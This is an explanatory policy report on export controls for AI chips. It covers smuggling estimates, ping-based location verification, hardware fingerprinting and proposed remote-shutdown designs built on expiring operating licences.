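# Location verification for AI chips and the question of a government kill switch

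## What are AI chip export controls, and what would count as a kill switch?

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models in data centres. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them there. Many US lawmakers now want exported chips to include a way to check their location. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, over claims that its H20 chip could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denies that its chips contain a kill switch, which would allow this kind of remote shutdown, and argues that they never should. Part of the dispute comes from confusing location tracking with remote shutdown, since being able to locate a chip does not necessarily mean being able to disable it.

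### How the controls work

AI chips do a huge number of calculations at once, which suits them to training and running large models. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), they contain billions of transistors and need scarce, specialized memory, and only a few companies can make them. Nvidia leads in design, TSMC of Taiwan in fabrication, and ASML of the Netherlands in the machines that fabrication needs. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that this concentrated supply chain makes chips an unusually good place for governments to apply rules. Unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and house. High-end AI chips were also less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at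 them affects little else.

An export control is a legal rule that bars the sale of listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or requires a license for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls on AI chips. They also cover chips made in Taiwan, because those chips depend on US technology. They apply to later sellers who re-export a chip as well as to the first exporter. The official reason for the controls is military. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states that advanced chips could be used for military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction.

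The US has changed which chips it restricts several times. The Commerce Department introduced the first general controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and widened them a year later. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall within the new limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when the department began to require a licence for that chip too, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. The US lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government.

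Since 19 November 2026, the latest rule has required a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with its headquarters or parent in the United States. The rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises, also requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting American chips over the internet, which Senator Tim Scott called unacceptable at a hearing on 3 December 2026 (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Checking a chip's location would not detect this kind of rental, because the chip stays in the same place.

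All these rules govern transactions, and BIS has much less control over what happens afterwards. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the bureau draws on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures, and inspections abroad. BIS does catch smugglers this way, but a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is another chance for diversion, the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its licence does not allow. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the initial export.

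Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments. This works only for shipments that officials already suspect. Inspections show where a server is only on the day of the visit. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

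### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody now disputes that smuggling happens, but its scale is much less certain. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate at the December hearing that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

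CSET cites "one estimate" of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 together, or roughly one to two of the largest AI supercomputers as of early 2026. The closest published match is Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips, with a 90% range from 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Epoch AI's headline number is larger, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 and a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, and many of the smuggled chips are newer and faster than that. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

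Epoch AI reached these numbers from two directions. The first starts with known cases of diversion, drawn from indictments and press investigations, and then corrects for what nobody has seen. Stripped down, the calculation is:

smuggled total ≈ (alleged diversion × share that really reached China) ÷ share of diversion that comes to light

The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total, and both were still allegations when Epoch AI published in April 2026. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at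 Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but some may have another explanation, and Epoch AI models the number diverted as anywhere from none to all of them.

Estimates of the total number of diverted chips depend more on the assumed detection rate than on any single case. If 10% of diverted chips are detected, the true total is ten times the known total; if 80% are, it is only 1.25 times. Epoch AI uses this full range, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This is reasonable when there is no direct evidence, but it means the most important number in the calculation rests partly on analogy.

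The second method starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. The model multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, against 530,000 for the first method. The combined median of 660,000 is above the midpoint of the two because both distributions have long upper tails.

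Other estimates look similar, but they are not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk based its two-year figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents on that estimate, and Epoch AI modelled its seller-based calculation on CNAS's. An error in the assumed number of sellers, or in their sales, would therefore affect all three.

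Customs records are a better cross-check because they don't depend on those assumptions. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Other kinds of misreporting can also cause such gaps, so this is evidence of smuggling but not proof. Searches for individual shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade through public records, identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says this is almost certainly an undercount because it includes only chips that the available documents mention explicitly.

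### Firmware, signing keys and attestation

The proposals for checking on chips after a sale mostly rely on security features that makers build into chips for other reasons. One is control over firmware, the low-level software that governs how the hardware starts and runs. A chip that ran any firmware it received would be easy to sabotage, so the maker signs each version by combining a short fingerprint of the code with a signing key, a secret number that only the maker holds. The chip contains a matching public number, which can check signatures but cannot create them. At start-up, the hardware compares the signature with the code, and if someone has altered even one character, the check fails and the code does not run.

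Requiring signed firmware keeps thieves and hackers out. It also prevents the chip's owner from rewriting the firmware, though the company that sold the chip can still change it by signing a new version. The owner usually still decides whether to install an update.

Attestation uses a different key, a secret number unique to each chip. The maker gives the chip this number during manufacture and keeps the matching public key. To check the chip later, someone sends it a new random number. The chip returns that number with its identity and a fingerprint of its current firmware, all signed with its secret key. A valid signature shows that this particular chip replied and what firmware it was running, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old reply.

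But attestation doesn't show where a chip is. A signed reply from Shenzhen looks the same as one from Kuala Lumpur, so the leading proposals also time how long the reply takes to arrive. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that software alone could probably do this in the near future, at fairly low cost. If so, a chipmaker could add a location check to some chips after selling them.

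### Four powers over one chip in Malaysia

An outsider might be able to see where a chip is, record who holds it, restrict what it does, or stop it from working. Public debate tends to conflate these four powers, and a hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys a server containing an Nvidia H200 for a data centre in Johor, next to Singapore. The company has no American parent, so the seller obtains a BIS licence. A year later, the company quietly sells the server to a broker, who ships it to Shenzhen.

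An outsider who can only see the chip's location would find that its replies no longer fit Johor or have stopped. This would give an investigator only a lead, because a chip also stops replying when it breaks or someone unplugs it. The chip in Shenzhen would keep training models at full speed. Nvidia has started to require a similar check. On 30 November 2026, it announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

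A chip's location means little without a record of where the chip should be. A chip found in Penang may have been stolen, or its owner may have lawfully moved it to a second data centre. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) therefore recommends that a single body (BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party) know the intended location of every chip, even after several changes of owner. Such a register needs no special feature in the chip, but it would give its keeper considerable power, because the keeper would know who was supposed to own how much computing capacity, and where.

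Restriction is the first of the four powers that changes what the chip does. Its best-known form is geofencing, which lets a chip work, or work fully, only in approved places. The chip in Shenzhen might run at a tenth of its speed, or lose the ability to link to other chips, which would make it nearly useless for training a large model. The honest customer in Johor also has reason to worry, because anyone abroad who controls the list of approved places can remove Malaysia from it.

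An outsider with the power to stop the chip could make it do no work at all, wherever it was. The outsider could do this by sending a command or by declining to renew an operating licence, a signed permission that the chip needs to keep working. Technical writers treat this as a separate mechanism from location checking, but they sometimes connect the two when they describe uses. O'Gara and colleagues, for example, treat location checks and operating licences as distinct designs, yet suggest in passing that reliable location reports could help with deactivating chips in countries under export controls, so a reader in Beijing could find the connection in their paper.

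Here, a kill switch means any way for someone other than the owner to stop a chip or sharply slow it. A switch that only Nvidia controlled would count, even if no government could use it, and so would a geofence severe enough to cripple the chip. The Johor company's own off button would not count, nor would a mechanism that only observes or records.

A backdoor is a hidden or mandated way into a device that the device's owner does not control. It differs from a kill switch in that it may let an outsider copy data without stopping the device. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) recounts that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, asked about US government backdoors when it sought answers about American chips. Both terms are hard to apply to a chip that has no stop command today but whose maker could add one in a signed update. Such a chip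 contains no kill switch yet, and its owner is protected by the maker's restraint and by the freedom to refuse the update.

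## How can a chip show where it is?

Finding an AI chip is harder than finding a phone. A phone contains several radios, and its owner usually wants its location to be accurate. An AI chip has no radio and sits in a metal server inside a closed building, and its owner may profit from hiding it. A useful location check has to work indoors, even when the owner lies.

### Satellites, phone masts and inspectors

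Satellite positioning is a poor way to verify a chip's location. A GPS receiver works out its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites, and then has to report that position to somebody. In a 2024 paper for IAPS, Brass and Aarne put the precision of GPS at about 3 to 100 metres. They also warn that satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and that faking them can cost as little as $200. An operator could run a cable from a rooftop antenna to the servers, but the operator would then control the cable, and the chip would report whatever position came down it.

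Phone masts and Wi-Fi routers are closer than satellites and often work better indoors. A device that picks up several transmitters at known places can work out its position to within about 50 to 500 metres in a city. But the chip would typically need an antenna, and IAPS considers the underlying protocols too insecure to rely on against someone determined to cheat. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes a more secure version that uses the 5G phone network and a dedicated security chip, which could also act against a device that fails the check. This needs new hardware, so it wouldn't work for chips already in use.

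Systems installed together could also keep exchanging messages so that each can confirm that the others are still nearby, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes. This would reveal the theft of one server from a large installation, but not the smuggling of the whole installation, because the machines would still be together.

The other methods rely on people. The simplest is to ask the owner or follow the invoices and shipping records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates the effectiveness of such paperwork checks as low because people can forge documents and hide behind shell companies. It rates video inspections as medium, partly because an owner could now show the inspector AI-generated video. It gives its highest rating to on-site inspections, short-notice demands that an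 owner send back a randomly chosen chip, and timed pings.

Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit in person. In the Supermicro case, the alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs, rather than just reading the stickers.

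| Method | Precision | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | About 3–100 m | Unreliable indoors; cheap to fake |
| Nearby transmitters | About 50–500 m in cities | Usually needs an antenna; insecure protocols |
| Owner's records | A street address | The owner can lie |
| On-site inspection | Exact, on the day of the visit | Expensive; staged equipment |
| Timed pings | About 10–1,000 km | Coarse; the chip must be online |

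Timed pings look like the least precise option, but they are often adequate for export rules, which mostly depend on which country a chip is in. An error of several hundred kilometres is often tolerable for that. The precision figures for the three electronic methods come from IAPS.

### How a timed ping works

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The server in the earlier example has a licence for a data centre in Johor. Suppose a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from that data centre. The check has five steps.

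1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number, called the challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends back the reply.
3. The landmark server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and uses the chip's public key to check the signature.
4. Software converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could have been. This gives a circle around Kuala Lumpur.
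5. The software compares the circle with the chip's registered location. If Johor is inside the circle and China is entirely outside it, the chip passes.

The distance limit in the fourth step is

d ≤ c(T − p) / 2

where d is the distance between the chip and the landmark server, c is the speed of the signal, T is the round-trip time, and p is the least time in which the chip could process the challenge. The division by two is there because the signal has to travel both ways.

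Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If p is close to zero and the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km from Kuala Lumpur. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, or 200 km per millisecond, so the limit falls to 1,000 km if the signal went by fibre.

The southern tip of Hainan, the Chinese island province nearest to Malaysia, is about 1,880 km from Kuala Lumpur, and Shanghai is about 3,750 km from it. Both are outside even the larger circle. A chip in Hainan would need at least 12.5 milliseconds to reply at the speed of light, or 18.8 through a straight fibre. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 25 or 37.5 milliseconds, respectively. Real replies would take longer because cables bend around coastlines and equipment along the route adds delays.

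The choice of speed matters more when the reply is slower. A 15-millisecond reply puts the chip within 1,500 km if the signal travels through fibre, which rules out Hainan. At the speed of light, the limit is 2,250 km, and the chip could be in Hainan. Most long-distance internet traffic travels through fibre, but radio links through the air run at almost the full speed of light, so a verifier who uses the fibre figure is assuming that the smuggler isn't using such a link.

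The value of p involves a similar choice. The forum post *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location* suggests that signing probably takes less than a millisecond. Subtracting that time makes the circle smaller, but is safe only if nobody can make the chip sign faster. Setting p to zero avoids this problem and, at light speed, adds only 150 km to the circle's radius for each millisecond of real signing time.

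That matters little in Malaysia, which is a long way from China. It would be a serious problem in Vietnam, one of the countries on the smuggling routes that C4ADS traced. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark server in the city would have to receive a reply within 0.93 milliseconds to rule out China, assuming the signal travels at light speed. Signing the reply alone might take most of that time. A ping check on a chip in Hanoi would therefore need either a well-tested value for p or some other evidence.

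### Why delay works in only one direction

The owner of a smuggled chip can easily delay its replies, for example by holding them back or sending them on a longer route. This increases T, so the circle gets bigger and the chip looks as if it might be farther away. To look nearer, the chip would have to reply before the challenge reached it, which it can't do because it doesn't know the random number in advance. Using an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to forward the challenge to Shenzhen doesn't help either, because the signal still has to travel to Shenzhen and back, about 2,500 km each way.

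The signature and the random number provide this protection, and ordinary internet pings have neither. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) reports that an attacker can fake a chosen location to within a few tens of kilometres by combining early and late replies to unprotected pings.

The rule also fails if the verifier uses typical internet speeds instead of the physical limit. IAPS warns that a private, uncongested fibre line would be faster than a model of normal delays predicts. A chip on that line would look closer than it was. Using the physical limit avoids this error but makes the circles larger, because most connections are much slower than light in fibre.

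IAPS therefore separates two problems. The first is finding a chip that could be anywhere, which IAPS considers unsolved in several respects. The second is confirming that a chip is outside a restricted country, and IAPS thinks chipmakers should probably add this capability as soon as possible. One fast reply to one well-placed landmark server is enough to confirm it, but a slow reply is inconclusive. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) likewise argues that a high round-trip time is not evidence that a chip has left or entered any particular region, because the operator can always add delay.

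### How small the circles get

Alpay and Alpay also tested this on real machines, using rented chips and public internet measuring stations. In one test, they timed connections to 30 stations. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which was enough to rule out nine of eleven false locations. The true site, Sofia, passed, as did Reykjavik, one of the false locations.

A second test, on an Nvidia B200, did far better because more stations were near the machine. With 169 stations replying, the method placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all eleven false locations. The closest station had a round-trip time of 0.79 milliseconds, which at fibre speed means the chip was at most 79 km away. For an older V100 chip, the nearest usable station was farther away, and the method was accurate only to within 270 km. Precision therefore depends mostly on how many stations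 there are and where they are.

One of the 169 stations reported a round-trip time that was physically impossible for its registered position, presumably because someone had recorded the wrong location. The researchers discarded its result. A verification system therefore needs accurate locations for its own stations.

These tests timed the host computer's network connection and did not require a signed reply from the chip. They show how precise the method can be when the host's operator is honest, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would work against a smuggler, who might connect a different machine.

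### Costs and design

CSET's September 2026 study, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most detailed attempt to work out whether location verification is worth doing. The researchers sorted the possible methods into physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes satellite, network-based and ping-based methods. They then judged whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. GPS, for instance, is accurate but not secure. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed pings currently meet all four criteria.

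CSET rejects mail-in inspections on security grounds, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate short-notice return requests as highly effective. The disagreement probably depends on how short the notice is. A smuggler in Shenzhen can mail a chip to an inspector just as an honest owner in Johor can, so the test only works if the deadline is too tight for the extra journey. The two papers agree about pings, but CSET's agreement is more independent because Grunewald works at IAPS, which had been recommending them since 2024.

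The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips pings and inspections would each detect per dollar. Inspections did not beat pings in any of them, which strongly supports ranking pings first, at least within the range of assumptions the team tried. The simulations don't show whether pings are worth their cost, and CSET is cautious on that question. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects pings to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' expenses. Feldgoise said it was unknowable how much smuggling those added expenses would deter.

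IAPS had been more optimistic in 2024, when it estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That budget looks small for a large network. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), which criticises the whole idea, cites CSET's range of 39 to 500 landmark servers. Spread over 500 servers, $1 million is $2,000 each, which might rent a small virtual machine for a few years but would not pay for much security. With 39 servers, it is about $25,600 each. In both cases, nothing is left for updating the chips or investigating the ones that fail. The IAPS estimate is more plausible for a basic system than for one that could withstand a serious smuggling ring.

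CSET recommends a centralised ping system, with physical inspections to follow up the leads it produces. A third party certified by BIS would run the landmark servers. Under its proposal, BIS would first let each company choose its own form of location verification. After a testing period, BIS could mandate what worked best or keep letting companies choose.

The designers also have to decide which part of the system signs the replies. According to R Street, CSET considered three options. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure. Dedicated hardware is the most secure, but nobody can add it to chips already in the field. CSET chose firmware as a compromise, using the trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the chip that holds its attestation keys. Some export-controlled chips don't have this environment, so a firmware update could not add them to the system on the same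 terms. R Street also objects that opening a network path to the environment could weaken its security.

Early doubts about whether anyone could build a location verification system for chips now look mistaken, but how much smuggling it would catch is still an open question. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued that the proposed law did not match the technical realities of how people build, deploy and move chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated ping-based tracking as highly feasible, but with a timescale of two to four years. By September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald counted it among the methods that could be implemented in about a year. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes as using communication delays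 among other data, already covers more than 100,000 chips. CSET makes a different criticism, that the shortcomings of location verification limit its "effectiveness and ultimate net value" and have had too little attention.

### Stolen keys and hardware fingerprints

A valid reply shows that something holding the chip's secret key was inside the circle. Normally only the chip holds that key. If a smuggler extracted it, a decoy in Malaysia could answer the pings while the chip worked in China, and the reply times would still be consistent with a chip in Malaysia.

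*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a timing check needs only reliable proof of identity from the device, and that better physical protection for the key that proves identity would make the result much more trustworthy. That protection is limited on today's chips, and Nvidia's security features for these keys are not meant to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in a laboratory. An attacker would still have to repeat the work for every chip, because each has a different key. Key theft is therefore a greater concern when the attacker is a government with a well-equipped laboratory than when it is a broker reselling a few servers.

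Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying a chip by its physical quirks rather than by a stored key, which could be stolen. Their program makes different parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. This order serves as a fingerprint because it varies from chip to chip with tiny manufacturing differences. A number called a seed changes the conditions of the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The maker would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip, and a landmark server would later request one of them at random, so a smuggler couldn't reuse an old answer.

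In the paper, from a workshop at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented Nvidia H200s. They ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, for 480 runs in total. They treated eight of each ten runs as the maker's records and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run matched correctly 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they took the better match from two runs, accuracy was 100% (interval 98.5% to 100%).

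All 24 chips were the same model, which makes this a fairly demanding test. Alpay and Alpay also report perfect separation between two chips with a different fingerprinting method, but those were different Nvidia products, which are easier to tell apart. A real system would have to cover hundreds of thousands of chips rather than 24, so there would be more chances for two to look alike. Tee and Happel say they would probably need more fingerprints from each chip to keep the accuracy high, and they have not yet tested whether the fingerprints survive shipping, restarts and temperature changes. Alpay and Alpay found that their own fingerprints were very stable under heavy load, but only over six hours.

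Timing may be the harder problem. Each run of Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds, compared with perhaps a millisecond for a signature, and all of that time counts as part of p in the distance formula. Someone who could run the program 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide an extra 2,900 km of fibre. That is more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise that an adversary might speed up the program or simulate the chip, and they call for repeated attempts to break the scheme before anyone relies on it.

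Alpay and Alpay avoid this by measuring the network delay separately from the fingerprint. But a verifier then needs some way to be sure that the quick reply and the fingerprint came from the same machine. For now, fingerprints look most useful as a second check on a chip that already signs its replies.

### Offline sites, warehouses and rented chips

Some data centres have no connection to the internet, often for security reasons, so pings cannot reach them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, suggests periodic on-site audits instead. This is reasonable for a small number of sites, but it brings back the expense of inspections, and a smuggler could claim to be running an offline site.

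Chips are also offline before anyone installs them. Avellar and Grunewald note that pings reveal little about chips during shipping and storage. A smuggler who diverts a shipment on its way from the factory doesn't need to fake a reply from the approved data centre, because the chips were never there. The only sign in the system would be that the chips had not come online, so it is important to record when each chip should do so, as well as where.

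Inspections and pings cover some of each other's weaknesses. A dummy server with the right stickers might fool an inspector, but it cannot sign the challenge sent in a ping. Someone with a stolen key might be able to sign a landmark server's challenge, but an inspector could find that the chip is missing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using pings as a continuous first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong, and CSET suggests much the same.

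Neither method helps with remote rental, since the rented chip never leaves its approved site. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies that want to get around the export rules. If location checks made smuggling more expensive, some of those companies would presumably rent instead. Catching them requires checking who the customers are and how much computing power they use. Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026) relays a report from The Information that Nvidia now requires specialised cloud firms to hand over customer lists before it allocates chips to them.

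### When a chip stops replying

A competent smuggler would most likely disconnect the chip from the landmark servers. Location checks of this kind need the owner's cooperation. IAPS describes them as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about their chips, and an owner with something to hide can decline to make any. A disconnected chip loses no computing power unless it also needs permission to keep running.

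IAPS lists chips that have stopped reporting among the suspicious cases that regulators could look into. How suspicious they are depends on how many chips with honest owners also stop reporting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smugglers have diverted 100 of 10,000 exported chips and that all 100 are silent. If 3% of the other 9,900 are also silent because they have broken down, are in storage or have lost their connection, that adds 297 chips with honest owners. An inspector who picked a silent chip would then have about a one in four chance of finding a diverted one, compared with one in a hundred for a chip picked at random. That would greatly help an agency with few inspectors, but silence would be a poor basis for punishing anyone, since about three out of four silent chips belong to honest owners.

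Looking at which chips go silent together, and when, can improve those odds. One chip that drops out of a server is probably faulty. If several hundred chips from the same shipment go silent in the same week, breakdowns are a less likely explanation. If chips belonging to many unrelated customers go silent at the same moment, the fault is more likely to be in the network or the landmark servers, which R Street points out can be attacked. The regulator can also ask the owner to reconnect the chip. Most honest owners can do this or show an inspector the broken part, but the company in Johor that sold its server to a broker can do neither.

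Even then, the silence would show only that no valid reply had reached a landmark server, not that the chip was in Shenzhen or any other particular place. But if the export licence required regular replies, the company would still be in breach, and BIS could refuse its next application without finding out where the chip had gone.

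## What would it take to switch a chip off from afar?

A smuggler can now disconnect a chip from the landmark servers without losing any computing power, whereas remote shutdown would stop the chip from working. The obvious method is to send the chip a command to stop, but an owner who can cut the chip off from a landmark server can also block that command.

### Commands and expiring permissions

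In a command design, the chip runs until it receives a valid message telling it to stop. In a lapse design, the chip stops when its permission to run expires, unless someone renews it first.

The command design depends on the message arriving, and the owner controls every cable into the building. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that an expiring licence is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner could block any stop signal. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives much the same reason for choosing a lapse design, which is that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place. (Petrie also co-wrote the first paper, so this is one argument made twice.)

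If the H200 that a broker moved from Johor to Shenzhen had a command design, the broker could keep it on an isolated network and use it for years. With a lapse design, isolation would stop it. The chip counts down the work it may still do, much as a prepaid electricity meter counts down its credit, and stops at zero without needing an outside signal.

Stop commands would still work on chips that stay online. Most of those presumably belong to honest customers, so a stop command would work poorly against smugglers and better against a law-abiding cloud company whose government was in a dispute with Washington. A design in which permission to run lapses unless renewed would affect both, but every honest owner would then need regular renewals, and any interruption would stop their chips too.

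The operating licence in these designs is a small file, separate from the export licence that BIS grants to a seller.

### An operating licence in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed plan for adding operating licences to existing chips. Each licence is a file, signed by a regulator, that contains the ID of one chip, a licence number, and an allowance measured in clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at 2 billion cycles per second.

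The chip then works as follows:

1. At start-up, the hardware checks that the chipmaker signed the firmware.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's memory for an unused licence. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence already used, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error, requests a licence and refuses to compute.
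4. If a licence passes, the chip records its number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and goes back to the second step.

None of these steps needs an internet connection. The operator of an offline data centre could collect the IDs of its chips, email them to the regulator from another computer, and carry the licences in by hand.

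Petrie's design needs three hardware features. The first is firmware verification, without which the owner could install firmware that doesn't require a licence. The second is rollback protection, a record of the oldest firmware version that the chip will accept. The record can only change to a newer version, so the owner can't reinstall a genuine version from before the licensing scheme. The third is secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off and which the owner can't easily rewrite. The chip uses it to store a record of the licences it has already used.

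Nvidia's published description of the H100 mentions firmware verification and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip must also have secure memory, because it has to store the minimum firmware version somewhere. The inference is sensible, but it doesn't show how much of that memory is unused. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If it had 100, and each licence permanently used up one, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover a five-year life.

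A lapse design stops a chip only when the owner's remaining allowance runs out. A regulator that issues 18-day licences may have to wait 18 days for a chip to stop, or longer if the owner has saved up several. Petrie suggests that the regulator require a signed report that the old licences are used up before it issues new ones. A chip could also request fresh permission every time it starts, with a new random number in each request. It would then need no record of old licences, but someone would have to answer each request promptly.

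The chipmaker has more power in this scheme than the regulator, because it signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key. It could replace that key, or remove the licence check altogether, by signing a new version. Petrie wants a regulator to make the licensing decisions because a chipmaker might, for example, worry about bad publicity from refusing a customer. But the regulator would still depend on the chipmaker's cooperation for as long as the scheme ran.

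Petrie accepts that physical tampering might defeat the firmware version, but thinks such attacks could be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. If so, the scheme would be more useful against commercial smugglers than against a government laboratory.

### Thousands of small switches

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to withstand better-equipped attackers. It spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip instead of relying on one piece of firmware. Each block controls something the chip needs, such as part of its addition circuitry or a junction that routes data, and does that job only while it has its own allowance.

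A block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature before adding to its allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops working, which makes the chip's calculations come out wrong.

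An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, and then repeat the work on each additional chip, whereas in most computer security a single weak point is enough. The blocks also hold no secrets worth stealing, because they need only a public key to check a signature.

The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Designing a chip around them might be a bigger problem, since they could complicate its physical layout and a faulty block could stop a legitimate user's chip.

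The licensing authority would also have to issue many licences. Petrie calculates that a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, using two licences per block per day, would need 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers can sign messages at that rate, but honest customers would depend on the service never failing for long. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days to allow time to restore a broken connection, and carrying them on storage devices in an emergency. Even so, a chip that restarted during an outage would have no allowance until new licences arrived. The firmware design is less vulnerable to this because it can keep unused licences in memory.

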